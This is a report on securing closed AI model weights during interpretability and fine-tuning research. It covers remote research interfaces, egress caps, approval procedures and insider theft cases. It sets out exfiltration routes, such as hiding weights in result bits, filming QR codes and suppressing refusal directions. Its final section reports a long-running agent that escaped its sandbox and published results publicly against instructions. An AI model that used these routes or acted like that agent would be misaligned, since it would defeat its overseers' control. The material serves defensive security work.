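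Unless bulk activations stay inside the protected system, an alarm based only on data volume would therefore either go off constantly during ordinary interpretability work or miss the theft of a whole model.

### Interpretability tools, recipes and unsafeguarded checkpoints

A trained interpretability tool condenses all that data. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of up to about a million directions, as well as transcoders, which learn to imitate one of the model's sublayers. Google could publish both because the Gemma weights were already public.

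A dictionary for a closed model is of little use to someone who cannot access the model. It is more useful to someone who can already change the model's activations, because it may show which direction to suppress to weaken refusals. Transcoders for every layer would approximate more of the model's computation, though not the attention steps that move information between tokens.

Someone who obtains a training recipe can't run anything with it and still has to pay for the computing, but avoids much of the research. The recipe may fit in a few pages, so a cap on data transfers wouldn't catch it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank areas of security work. Using special hardware to protect sensitive components while they are in use ranked fourth for importance, and the description of this area includes code and data as well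 as weights.

A checkpoint without safety training is dangerous even if nobody copies it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to help with a cyberattack. The evaluator needs only black-box access, because typing questions is enough. Someone who can't see the model's internals can therefore have more immediate power to do harm than a researcher who reads activations.

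### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has published the most detailed public attempt to match access with risk. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. The participants came from AI companies, evaluation organisations, government and cybersecurity, and some reviewed drafts. Google supported the project.

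The matrix's eight rows are types of access, including sending queries, reading internals, changing internals and seeing training data. Its eight columns are risks: model theft, capability reconstruction (learning enough about how a company built a model to build a similar one), manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that outlasts its permission. A rating of HIGH means an attack would be much harder without that type of access. MED means the access helps but isn't the main route, and LOW means it helps only indirectly or to a limited extent.

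Three cells show how this works:

- **Queries and model theft: MED.** An attacker could train a copy on the model's answers or abuse the interface to replicate it. The evidence cited includes Carlini and colleagues' attack.
- **Reading internals and model theft: HIGH.** An attacker could copy the weights directly. The cell cites RAND's work on securing weights.
- **Training data and capability reconstruction: HIGH.** Methods, data pipelines and alignment techniques amount to a blueprint. The cell cites no evidence.

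Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical, partly because companies disclose few incidents. The matrix covers outside evaluators of closed models, so a company would have to adapt it for its own staff. The ratings also measure how much a type of access helps an attacker, not how much the attack would harm the company.

Like the three access levels, the table's rows are too broad for approving individual experiments. The "Model internals (read)" row covers both activations and weights, with a single rating of HIGH for theft. The row for changing internals also groups steering, which ends with the run, with weight editing, which affects everyone who later uses that copy.

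### Rating each object

The ratings below apply to a closed frontier model and treat separately the things that the matrix combines. They are judgements based on the evidence above, and a company would need to adjust them for its own models.

| Object | What someone could do with it | Cost of loss | What changes the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, remove its safeguards, pass it on | Very high | Falls if the company publishes the model |
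| Checkpoint without safety training | Get harmful help immediately | Very high for a copy, high for queries | Falls if the model has few dangerous abilities |
| Training recipe | Build a similar model with less research | High | Falls as the method ages or rivals discover it |
| Raw activations | Recover prompts and, with enough matched pairs, some weights | Low for a few thousand from public text, high in bulk | Rises with the confidentiality of the prompts |
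| Gradients | Learn about weights with fewer queries | Medium | Low for summary scores, high for full weight gradients |
| Trained interpretability tools | Find which directions to change in a model they can reach | Medium | Rises for transcoders covering every layer |
| Output probabilities | Learn the model's width and perhaps its last layer | Low | Rises with full score lists or very many queries |

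If a company treats every kind of access like access to the weights, a researcher who needs a few thousand activations must wait for the same approval as one who needs a copy of the model. Researchers then have a reason to ask for the copy, which increases the number of people who could leak it.

Treating only weights as sensitive leaves other valuable material exposed. For example, an employee might learn about training methods from OpenAI's shared code repository even if it contains no weights. A team might also finish a project and leave 16 terabytes of activations from customer conversations on an ordinary research machine, where anyone able to run the model could turn them back into text.

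## Running experiments on a model without holding its weights

A company can avoid both mistakes by keeping the weights and the bulky data in one protected place and running experiments there. With a remote research interface, the researcher sends a short program to a server that holds the model, and the server runs it and returns only the results. This would suit the project on whether a model represents that it is being tested, which needed six megabytes of results from what would have been a petabyte of activations.

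### Garcon

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes such an interface, which Anthropic's interpretability team originally built because its models had outgrown single computers, not for security. A researcher started a server by giving it a name and the location of a saved model, then connected to it from a script or an interactive notebook (a document that runs code piece by piece). The server exposed named points inside the model, and the researcher could attach a function to any of them. The function received the activations at that point, and could save some of them and return altered values for the model to use instead.

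Because the function ran on the server, it could reduce the data before sending it to the researcher. Suppose a researcher wants to know which words most strongly activate each neuron (one position in a layer's list of activations). The server can run the model on millions of passages, keep the ten strongest activations for each neuron and discard the rest. Elhage and colleagues estimated that returning every activation to the researcher would be orders of magnitude slower.

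The team came to use Garcon for essentially all its interpretability work, and other teams at Anthropic adopted it too. Researchers preferred it even for models they could have loaded themselves, partly because a server could keep a popular model loaded. This is good evidence that researchers will use models remotely if it saves them time.

This is weak evidence about whether researchers would accept restrictions, because Garcon had hardly any. The function could contain any Python code. Researchers could also use another command to get any table of weights by name, or download the weights from storage.

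### One request from laptop to result

NNsight, a programming library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a public service that hosts large models for researchers, use a more structured version of the same idea. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the researcher sends a list of mathematical operations instead of a program.

Suppose the researcher has found the direction that represents "this is a test" at layer 40. They want to know whether steering against it changes the model's answers to 500 yes-or-no questions about whether it would report its own mistakes. The request goes through five steps:

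1. **Writing.** The researcher's laptop holds an outline of the model, with the name and size of every layer but no weights. The researcher writes code that subtracts the direction at layer 40, takes the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and saves the difference. Nothing runs yet. NNsight turns the code into an intervention graph, which records each operation and where it connects to the model.
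2. **Checking.** NDIF confirms that the model's provider has given this researcher access. A company with secret weights would also compare each operation with what the researcher has permission to do, and work out how large the result will be.
3. **Running.** A large model is spread across many processors. Each one receives the whole graph and applies it to its own share of the weights. The changes last only for this run, so other researchers can use the same loaded model.
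4. **Reducing.** The server calculates the difference between the two scores and discards the activations. For a 500-token prompt, one layer of the example model produces 10 megabytes of activations, and the difference takes up four bytes.
5. **Returning.** The server puts the saved values in a results store, and the laptop collects them. With and without steering, 500 questions give 1,000 numbers, or four kilobytes.

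The graph makes checking much easier. It lists every operation and every saved value before anything runs, so the server can calculate the size of the result from the sizes of the layers. With an arbitrary Python program, a reviewer often can't tell what it will send back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues still kept the graph flexible by supporting all 217 basic operations of PyTorch, the software library many researchers use for their experiments.

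Newer versions of NNsight run the researcher's own Python code in a separate thread, which makes loops and conditions easier to write. NDIF's documentation has a section on a whitelist of Python modules for remote jobs. A list of permitted modules is harder to rely on than a list of permitted operations, because a program can combine harmless modules to do something unexpected. For this reason, a company guarding secret weights might reasonably prefer the older design.

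Computing the final measurement on the server also makes experiments faster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, which sends activations to the researcher's computer, where the researcher changes them and sends them back. NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it returned only the measured effect. Communicating with NDIF added a roughly constant delay regardless of model size. For models of three billion parameters or more, working remotely took less time than loading and running the model on a dedicated machine.

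NDIF's safeguards stop one researcher's experiment from interfering with another's. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that their design also took into account companies' wish to keep weights secret, and that a company could feasibly use the system for closed models. But NDIF hosts models with public weights, so it has not tested this use. Users work with a copy of the parameters, and the project page for *NNsight and NDIF* lists parameters among the things they can access. A company with secret weights would at least have to block requests that save parameters and limit paired writes and reads at neighbouring layers, which can reveal weights.

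### Fine-tuning through Tinker

*Tinker* describes a fine-tuning interface made by Thinking Machines, the AI company that Mira Murati leads. The researcher's program runs on an ordinary computer and mainly uses four commands. One computes gradients from training examples and a loss function (a measure of the error that training should reduce). The others update the model, generate text from it and save it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker opened to all customers on 12 December 2025.

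Tinker trains a small addition to the original weights, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA, and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. If *W* is a table of weights, the altered model uses *W + BA*, where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. When *W* has 8,192 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 32, *B* and *A* together contain 524,288 numbers, less than one percent of the about 67 million in *W*. Many researchers can train their own adapters on one shared copy of the model.

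Researchers often want to use a loss function that the service doesn't provide. Fireworks AI, which documents the same command, explains how this works without running their code beside the weights:

- The server runs the model on the examples and returns the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token.
- The researcher's computer uses those numbers to calculate the loss, and works out how the loss would change if each of them changed.
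- The server receives these gradients and carries the calculation back through the model to the adapter.

Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes this route as more flexible but slower. It is practical because little data has to move between the researcher's computer and the servers running the model. One log-probability takes up about four bytes per token, whereas one layer of activations in the example model takes up 20,000 bytes. Processing activations on the researcher's computer in the same way would require moving 5,000 times as much data for every layer.

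Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to limit the harm from untrustworthy AI, discusses the insider risk of giving researchers access to weights in *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*. Its informed guess is that 90 percent of the researchers who fine-tune models at frontier companies do so on machines that can read the weights. Such a researcher can save a copy, split it into pieces and take them out one at a time. They can also run the model without leaving a record of its outputs, for instance to practise ways to fool it when it monitors other systems.

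Redwood thinks that most machine-learning research inside these companies could do without such access. An interface like Tinker would cover most work on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. People who make models run faster can usually work with early, weak checkpoints, and research on initial training mainly uses small models. Redwood names interpretability as the main exception. (Redwood received early access to Tinker in return for bug reports and a mention in the launch announcement, but its argument concerns the design and would apply to a rival product.)

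Fine-tuning through an interface would also have been enough to restore the sandbagging models' performance in the auditing game described earlier. But a researcher could use such an interface to train a model to behave badly in ways that the service's monitors miss, and Redwood considers it unclear whether anyone can prevent or detect this.

Tinker has not been tested as a way of hiding weights either. It offers models with public weights, and Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains how customers can download what they have trained and merge it into a standalone model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full weights of Inkling, the company's own first model, can also be downloaded, as well as fine-tuned on Tinker. A company adapting the design for secret models could switch off downloads, since the server can generate text from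 an adapter without exporting it. Tinker already lets users set an expiry time for saved checkpoints.

| System | What the researcher sends | What it permits | What it blocks | Status of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcon | Any Python function | Reading and changing activations, computing gradients, reading weights | Almost nothing | Secret, but researchers could download them |
| NNsight with NDIF, 2024 design | A graph of operations | Reading and changing activations, computing gradients, temporary changes to weights | Lasting changes to the shared model | Public |
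| Tinker | Training examples and instructions, or gradients from a custom loss | Training adapters, generating text, exporting adapters | Reading activations, changing the original weights, running custom loss code on the server | Public |

A company would need something like NNsight for probes and steering, and something like Tinker for fine-tuning. These systems are evidence that researchers can do demanding work remotely, but they have not had to withstand a user trying to steal secret weights that were unavailable elsewhere.

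### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected computing environment in a given time. If an interface fails and a thief gains access to the weights, the limit makes it slower to copy them out.

Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them "preliminary" and gives no rate. The company hoped eventually to lower the rate until stealing weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of its network. If unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft, security systems could block the traffic. Anthropic also said that introducing the limits had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems. It saw the limits as preparation for possibly moving weights to networks with no outside connection.

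The security standard that these egress limits served did not cover insiders who had access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. Many interpretability researchers would fall into that group. The limits may still slow such insiders down, but Anthropic did not claim to be secure against them.

If outgoing traffic is limited to *r* bits a second, a file of *S* bytes takes 8*S*/*r* seconds to send. At one megabit (a million bits) a second, a one-terabyte model takes about 93 days and a one-gigabyte result about 2.2 hours. A company that reviews its outgoing traffic every week would have 13 chances to notice the theft of the model.

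But researchers share the connection, and one megabit a second carries only 10.8 gigabytes a day. If 200 researchers each export one gigabyte a day, the cap must rise to about 18.5 megabits a second. At that rate, someone could export the whole model in five days, possibly between two weekly reviews.

| Cap, megabits a second | Daily export for each of 200 researchers | Time for a 1-terabyte model to leave | Time for 16 terabytes of activations to leave |
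|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 6 megabytes | 2.3 years | 37 years |
| 1 | 54 megabytes | 93 days | 4.1 years |
| 18.5 | 1 gigabyte | 5 days | 80 days |

If *N* researchers each need to export *e* bytes a day, a model of *S* bytes can be exported in *S*/(*Ne*) days. The company can't do much about *S*, and reducing *N* means doing less research, but the remote interface reduces *e*. If every researcher exported six megabytes a day, as much as the whole test-awareness project needed, the company could cap exports so low that exporting a stolen model would take more than two years.

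Researchers have to train sparse autoencoders inside the boundary because, as the last column shows, sending a single layer's activations to an outside machine at one megabit a second would take over four years. The protected environment therefore needs processors and storage for research in addition to those that run the model. If a company leaves them out, researchers will soon ask it to raise the cap.

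These times assume that a thief can use the whole connection. If a quota limited each account to one gigabyte a day, one researcher would need 1,000 days to remove a terabyte, though someone controlling ten accounts would need only 100. A thief could also round each weight from eight bits to four, which would halve the time but reduce the model's quality somewhat.

### Locked rooms and secure enclaves

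Some experiments will need freer use of the weights than an interface allows. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish suggest in *Take SCIFs* that companies let outside auditors do this work in secure rooms, which intelligence agencies call sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. Visitors hand over their phones and belongings, the walls block sound and radio signals, guards control the entrance, and staff regularly search for hidden devices. An auditor inside can then have full access to a model but very few ways to take it out.

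The proposal responds to two leaks. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, reportedly because an employee of a business partner had leaked it. Meta's LLaMA had leaked earlier, a week after Meta announced it, although the company had planned to release the model gradually to researchers. Both companies had given outsiders a copy of the model, which a secure room would have made unnecessary, though neither leak came from an audit.

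Volkov and colleagues propose the idea in an opinion piece and have not tried it. They believe the rooms could be cost-effective in cities with many AI researchers, but leave the calculation for later. They also leave open whether working in one would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20, 50 or 90 percent. A 90 percent loss would leave about one day of useful work in a two-week audit.

Their milder suggestion is a locked-down laptop that can connect only to the company's research system. It has no working ports for a memory stick, printer or second display, so data can leave only through the screen and the keyboard. A phone can still film the screen, however. The largest standard QR code holds about three kilobytes, so a program that displayed ten a second would send out 30 kilobytes a second, or a terabyte in a little over a year. The laptop therefore offers much less protection at home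 than in a room where visitors give up their phones. The research system also has to prevent programs from reading the weights.

The weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard are sealed parts of a network, whereas a hardware enclave is a protected area inside a processor. A hardware enclave keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. The processor computes and signs a fingerprint of the program inside. The owner of the weights releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches that of a program the owner has approved.

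This could help with evaluations in which both sides have secrets. The developer encrypts the model, the evaluator encrypts the test questions, and both approve a program that runs the test and returns only the scores. Neither has to show its files to the other.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying data without obtaining a copy, has run trials of enclaves for AI evaluation. Its PySyft software handles the remote part of such work without an enclave. According to OpenMined's *Jobs API (.jobs)*, the data owner's server runs a researcher's code as a job, and the researcher can follow its progress and collect the result. This arrangement works well for evaluations with a fixed set of questions. It works less well for interpretability, because researchers revise their code after almost every result, and both sides would have to approve each revision's new fingerprint.

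An enclave also doesn't protect against a bad program that both sides have approved. If the program returns weights, the enclave will release them, so companies would still need to check results and limit their size. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted treated this hardware as something the industry still has to develop, and ranked a tamper-resistant module for storing weights eighth in importance among all areas of AI security.

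### Ways an interface can fail

The most serious security objection is that a researcher who can run arbitrary code can hide weights in an ordinary result. In a one-gigabyte file of 32-bit numbers, replacing the last eight bits of each number with stolen data would change each number by less than one part in 30,000, which few people would notice. The file would then carry 250 megabytes of weights. At one such file a day, removing a terabyte would take about 11 years, but a program that could tamper with the results of all 200 researchers in the earlier example could do it in 20 days.

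A company can make it harder to smuggle data out in experiment results by accepting only operations on an approved list and by rounding results, which destroys anything hidden in the last digits. It can also recompute a sample of results with its own code. Possible signs of smuggling include results much larger than the question requires, accounts that reach their quota every day, and digits that don't match the recomputed version. A thief who takes a little at a time could avoid the first two signs, so rounding and quotas matter more than detection.

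Researchers are more likely to complain that remote work slows down debugging. On their own machine they can pause a program and inspect it, but on a shared server they may wait in a queue only to learn that they mistyped a layer number. NNsight reduces the problem by checking the sizes and types of data on the researcher's computer before it sends a job. Researchers can also find most mistakes by testing on a small public model. Garcon's popularity suggests that the time saved on loading models can outweigh the inconvenience, although its users could run any code they liked. A company can tell whether its interface is too slow by tracking how many jobs fail and how long researchers take to get from a first attempt to a usable result.

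Another difficulty is that nobody can list in advance the operations that future methods will need. Tinker can handle a loss function that its designers did not anticipate, but it has no command for reading activations. The company therefore needs a way to review new code and run it inside the protected environment, and someone who regularly adds useful operations to the interface. Redwood argues that the interface would be worthwhile even if 10 percent of researchers still needed direct access, because security staff could concentrate on those researchers.

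When an interface has fallen behind, researchers will request more and more exceptions. They may also study whatever model is easiest to use. In a survey of 184 interpretability papers, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that 60.6 percent of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although much better open models were available. They suggest that engineering difficulties were part of the reason. If a company's safety team publishes mostly on old or small models, its managers should ask whether the team chose them for scientific reasons.

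If the interface is poor, some researchers will make private copies of weights or activations. This defeats the purpose of the interface, even when the researchers mean no harm. The signs are files the size of a checkpoint in unexpected places, processors running models with no matching job in the interface's records, and a team that keeps producing results while using the interface less and less.

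Removing researchers' permission to read the stored weights prevents the simplest kind of copying, which Garcon's users could do freely. The company also has to make the interface faster than working with a private copy, for example by keeping popular models loaded. Otherwise, researchers will ask for direct access, and somebody will have to decide on each request.

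## Approving access: time limits, second approvers and exceptions

Google developed much of its procedure for approving access to prevent outages as well as attacks. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) begins with an engineer who means to shut down an idle group of machines for maintenance but mistypes its name and shuts down a live group instead. Its second example is an engineer who takes a service down on purpose. A company can reduce both risks by not letting people run commands directly on live systems whenever they like.

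### No standing access

*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, describes a goal called "Zero Touch", in which engineers act on live systems through tools that make predictable, limited changes, much as researchers would use a remote interface. Some work always falls outside the tools, so the chapter also sorts direct access by the damage it could do. In its example, anyone in the company may read public data and groups with a business purpose may read sensitive data, but nobody has permanent access to highly sensitive data. The weights of a frontier model belong in the highly sensitive class.

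Suppose a researcher who traces circuits needs a day on a machine that can read the weights. Combining the controls in the chapter gives five steps:

1. **Asking.** The researcher names the model, the operation and the hours needed, and gives a reason. Google prefers reasons that software can check, such as a ticket number. When a support worker opens a customer's payment details, for example, a program can confirm that this customer opened the case cited. A research system could likewise refuse a request that cites a project on a different model.
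2. **Second approval.** Another person reads the request and approves or refuses it. This is two-party authorization, which Google calls multi-party authorization. The approver may notice an honest mistake, and a thief has to deceive or recruit somebody.
3. **Opening.** The system grants the rights in the request and no others.
4. **Expiry.** The rights lapse when the period ends, without anyone having to remember to remove them.
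5. **Review.** Somebody compares the log with the request. The records also show which requests keep coming back, so the company knows which tool to build next.

According to Anthropic, any employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. Permission then expires automatically. The company expects this to make it less likely that one compromised account exposes the weights. It discussed the control in a July 2023 post, *Frontier Model Security*, and described it in its 2025 report on the protections for Claude Opus 4.

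The value of a second approval depends on what the approver can see. Barrett and colleagues point out that people often approve broad access, such as membership of a group that can use live systems. An approver can be far more confident about one well-defined operation. A colleague can check a request to run a script that reads layer 40, but has to trust the person who requests eight hours with the weights. Logs have the same weakness, because they may record that a session began without usefully describing what happened in it, and even a full recording can be hard to audit.

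For exploratory work that can't be scripted in advance, Google falls back on a restricted machine through which all commands must pass. The machine may have no internet connection, keep fuller logs, reach only the relevant systems and require a colleague to approve each command. Approving every command would be impractical during a day of circuit tracing, but the other three restrictions would hinder a researcher little.

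A second approver also offers less protection if both people use the same kind of centrally managed computer, because an attacker who can take over one can probably take over the other. To address this, Google has the requester confirm very risky operations on a separate, hardened phone. Phone confirmation doesn't stop a dishonest requester, who will confirm the operation, so the company still needs a second approver.

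### Emergencies and exceptions

A faulty update to the authorization system could lock everyone out during an incident, so Google keeps a "breakglass" route that bypasses the system completely. Barrett and colleagues advise restricting it to the team that keeps the service running, and allowing the emergency route around network controls only from specific rooms with extra physical security. The company should monitor every use and test the route regularly to make sure it will work in an emergency.

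An emergency at an AI company might be a model damaging live systems at night, when somebody has to stop it and look at what it was doing. Interpretability researchers seldom need emergency rights of their own, because a conference deadline doesn't count as an emergency, and when there is one, the engineer on call can open emergency access and bring a researcher in.

Google usually has teams review their own emergency access, for instance at a weekly meeting. Colleagues know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps opening an unusual resource without needing it. A central security group separately looks for patterns that no single team would see, and may set tripwires that few people know about. If a team repeatedly uses emergency access for the same task, the normal tools probably lack a function.

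Exceptions tend to pile up. In 2025 Anthropic, which had just introduced more than 100 new security controls, listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its continuing work. Giving each exception an end date mostly prevents this buildup. A team that gains two exceptions a month has 24 after a year if none expires, but never more than about six if each lasts 90 days.

### Nine people's worth of waiting

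Suppose 60 researchers each make three access requests a week and wait two hours for each answer. They lose 60 × 3 × 2 = 360 hours a week, the working time of nine full-time people. The actual loss is smaller if they can do other work while they wait, and larger if requests made on Friday afternoon aren't answered until Monday.

Most of these requests will be similar, so the company can approve the common kinds in advance. A template might let any member of the interpretability team read up to ten layers of a named model until the end of the day, using a machine inside the protected network and up to 5,000 prompts, none of them from customers. Two people approve the template once, and requests that fit it then go through immediately. If templates cover 80 percent of requests, only 36 of the 180 have to wait, and the time lost falls to 72 hours.

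| Arrangement | Requests that wait each week | Hours lost | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request waits two hours | 180 | 360 | 9 |
| Templates cover 80 percent | 36 | 72 | 1.8 |
| No templates, but answers take 24 minutes | 180 | 72 | 1.8 |
| Templates, and answers take 24 minutes | 36 | 14.4 | 0.4 |

Keeping approvers on call (third row) achieves the same saving, but it is the worse choice. Reading a request properly takes perhaps 20 minutes, so approvers would spend 60 hours a week on 180 requests, and people who have to answer that many quickly will start skimming. With templates, they would spend 12 hours a week on 36 requests.

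Templates can turn back into standing access if a researcher can invoke one every morning for a year, because the daily expiry then restricts very little. The system should still record the person, project and reason for every use, cap the number of uses, and send a sample of them to a reviewer. Templates should not cover copying weights, making lasting changes to a shared model or reading customers' conversations, however often people ask.

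Refusals also slow researchers down, especially when they can't tell why the system denied a request. The cause is often trivial, such as a lapsed group membership. Barrett and colleagues suggest explaining more to people who already hold some privileges and almost nothing to those who hold none, because detailed explanations help an attacker work out the policy. A company's own researchers would usually be in the first group.

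### Approvers who always say yes

A second approver who approves almost every request adds very little protection. Suppose that ten people can request a copy of the weights, that each has Nevo's illustrative 98 percent chance of being trustworthy, and that each untrustworthy person makes one request in order to steal them. Without a second approver, the chance of no theft is about 82 percent. It rises to 83 percent if second approvers approve nine in ten of the bad requests, and to 98 percent if they approve one in ten. The second approval delays access in both cases.

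Some approvers say yes too easily because they are busy, and others because they find it awkward to refuse. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who gets a suspicious request from a manager, or from somebody standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit all or some of the approvals. They also warn that a system in which people can't comfortably say no has little value. Refusing is hard in a small research group, where the approver may want a favour from the same colleague the next day.

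The approver has to understand the work and be independent of the requester. For most requests, understanding matters more than independence, and a teammate can judge whether an experiment needs gradients from every layer. For a copy of the weights, the company should also require that the approver be outside the requester's reporting line and have no stake in the resulting paper.

Access records can show signs that requests are being approved out of habit. An approver may answer long requests within seconds, or two researchers may approve only each other's requests. The same justification may appear word for word on requests for different models. The refusal rate is harder to interpret, because a year without a refusal could mean that approvers aren't reviewing requests carefully or that researchers ask only for the access they need.

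The security team can test which of those explanations is right by submitting a few requests with an obvious fault, such as a project that ended last month, and counting how many are approved. If approvers normally caught half of such faults, the chance of five in a row passing would be 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, so five approvals are good evidence that nobody is reading the requests. A test request must not grant any access, even if someone approves it. Approvers should also know that the company sends test requests, because if they feel trapped, they will tend to refuse reasonable requests.

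### What exposed Linwei Ding

In the best-documented theft of AI secrets, a Google employee took information he was authorised to access. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software that lets graphics chips run AI workloads efficiently in its data centres. His job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the AI models they supported. He took designs and specifications rather than model weights.

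The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists the controls Google had in place, including guards, cameras, badge readers, a network that admitted only recognised devices, two-factor logins, and a system that logged certain data transfers. Software compared where people badged in with where they logged on, and Google limited network access from China. According to the indictment, only employees whose duties related to the trade secrets could access them.

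Ding's lawyers told the jury that Google had not taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. They argued that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and that some carried no confidentiality notice (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). The jury convicted him, but access for 160,000 people is hard to describe as need-to-know. Barrett and colleagues defend giving engineers broad access to source code because engineers learn from it and fix faults outside their own area, but that case is harder to make for chip specifications.

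According to prosecutors, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account over almost a year, starting in May 2022. A Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer in June 2022, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company.

Google did not notice until December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had uploaded them as evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On about 29 December, three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself as chief executive of his own company at an investor conference in Beijing. It then suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after the first. Camera footage also contradicted building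 records that placed him at his office on days when he was in China.

The logs had recorded activity that revealed the theft, but nobody connected that activity to a theft until outside news gave Google a reason to look. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which puts the download in the three weeks after his interview, when he had already signed the statement. A company that finds one unauthorised transfer should search the person's whole history and suspend their access before it accepts an explanation.

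A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused him a new trial, citing "overwhelming evidence" that he had meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But in August the judge acquitted him of espionage. The evidence suggested only that Ding had come to hope to make money from the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

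Ding's theft convictions stood, and on 1 September he was sentenced to one year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

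The five-step procedure probably would not have stopped him from getting any single document. The files concerned the systems he worked on, so a colleague would have had every reason to approve his requests. Approvers check whether a request makes sense, and an authorised user's requests usually do. Time limits might have helped more, because he would have had to keep giving reasons over many months, and a reviewer could have compared them with his actual work. But no company can route 160,000 people through a second approver for every document. The procedure suits a small number of very valuable objects, above all weights. Protecting everything else depends on limiting who can see it.

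### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's 2025 security standard left out "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. It promised robust controls against all other insiders, whom it called "basic". It also left out insiders whom a state has compromised.

The terms "basic" and "sophisticated" are misleading because they depend on whether someone may request access, not on skill. A skilled hacker in the sales department counts as basic, while a new interpretability researcher who may file a request counts as sophisticated. The standard therefore does not promise to stop anyone eligible for two-party authorization. Two-party authorization still protects against somebody who steals an eligible employee's account, and it makes theft harder for the employees themselves. When Anthropic announced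 the protections, it said it would keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats".

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued there that the line was unclear. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, yet Anthropic's models also run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose executives could order people to go to the machines. Habryka thought an attempt was unlikely, with about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider it worth the risk within a year. He objected that the promise seemed to cover these companies.

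Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company applied the standard to all its deployment environments, including cloud providers, and had made no exceptions, but he would not discuss particular partners. A colleague, called Holden in the thread, answered that Habryka's scenario was out of scope because a 14 May policy update had excluded sophisticated insiders. Holden took "insider" to include people at partner companies. Habryka estimated that this reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked had assumed 50 to 100.

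Holden doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He said he had understood the category to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the policy referred to "systems that process" them. He said he would argue for a clarification in the next version. He thought the models of the time mainly called for protection against individuals and small groups of terrorists, and that this threat required security that stopped most opportunistic attackers.

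Security specialists commonly count suppliers' staff as insiders, so Holden's use of the word is reasonable. The phrase he could not explain is a bigger problem for researchers, because a remote research interface is a system that processes model weights. On a literal reading, someone who can only submit a probe and receive four bytes per prompt is therefore a sophisticated insider. A definition based on who can obtain a copy of the weights would put that person in the first group and give the company a reason to move more researchers onto the interface. These definitions come from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and later versions may differ.

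### Agents on a researcher's account

Researchers increasingly hand work to AI agents, which write code, run it and decide what to do next. The easiest way to set up an agent is to let it use the researcher's own account. The agent then has all the researcher's permissions, including any temporary access that is currently active.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some employees a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During one internal evaluation, its instructions were to post results only to the company's chat system. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published the results in a public code repository.

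OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

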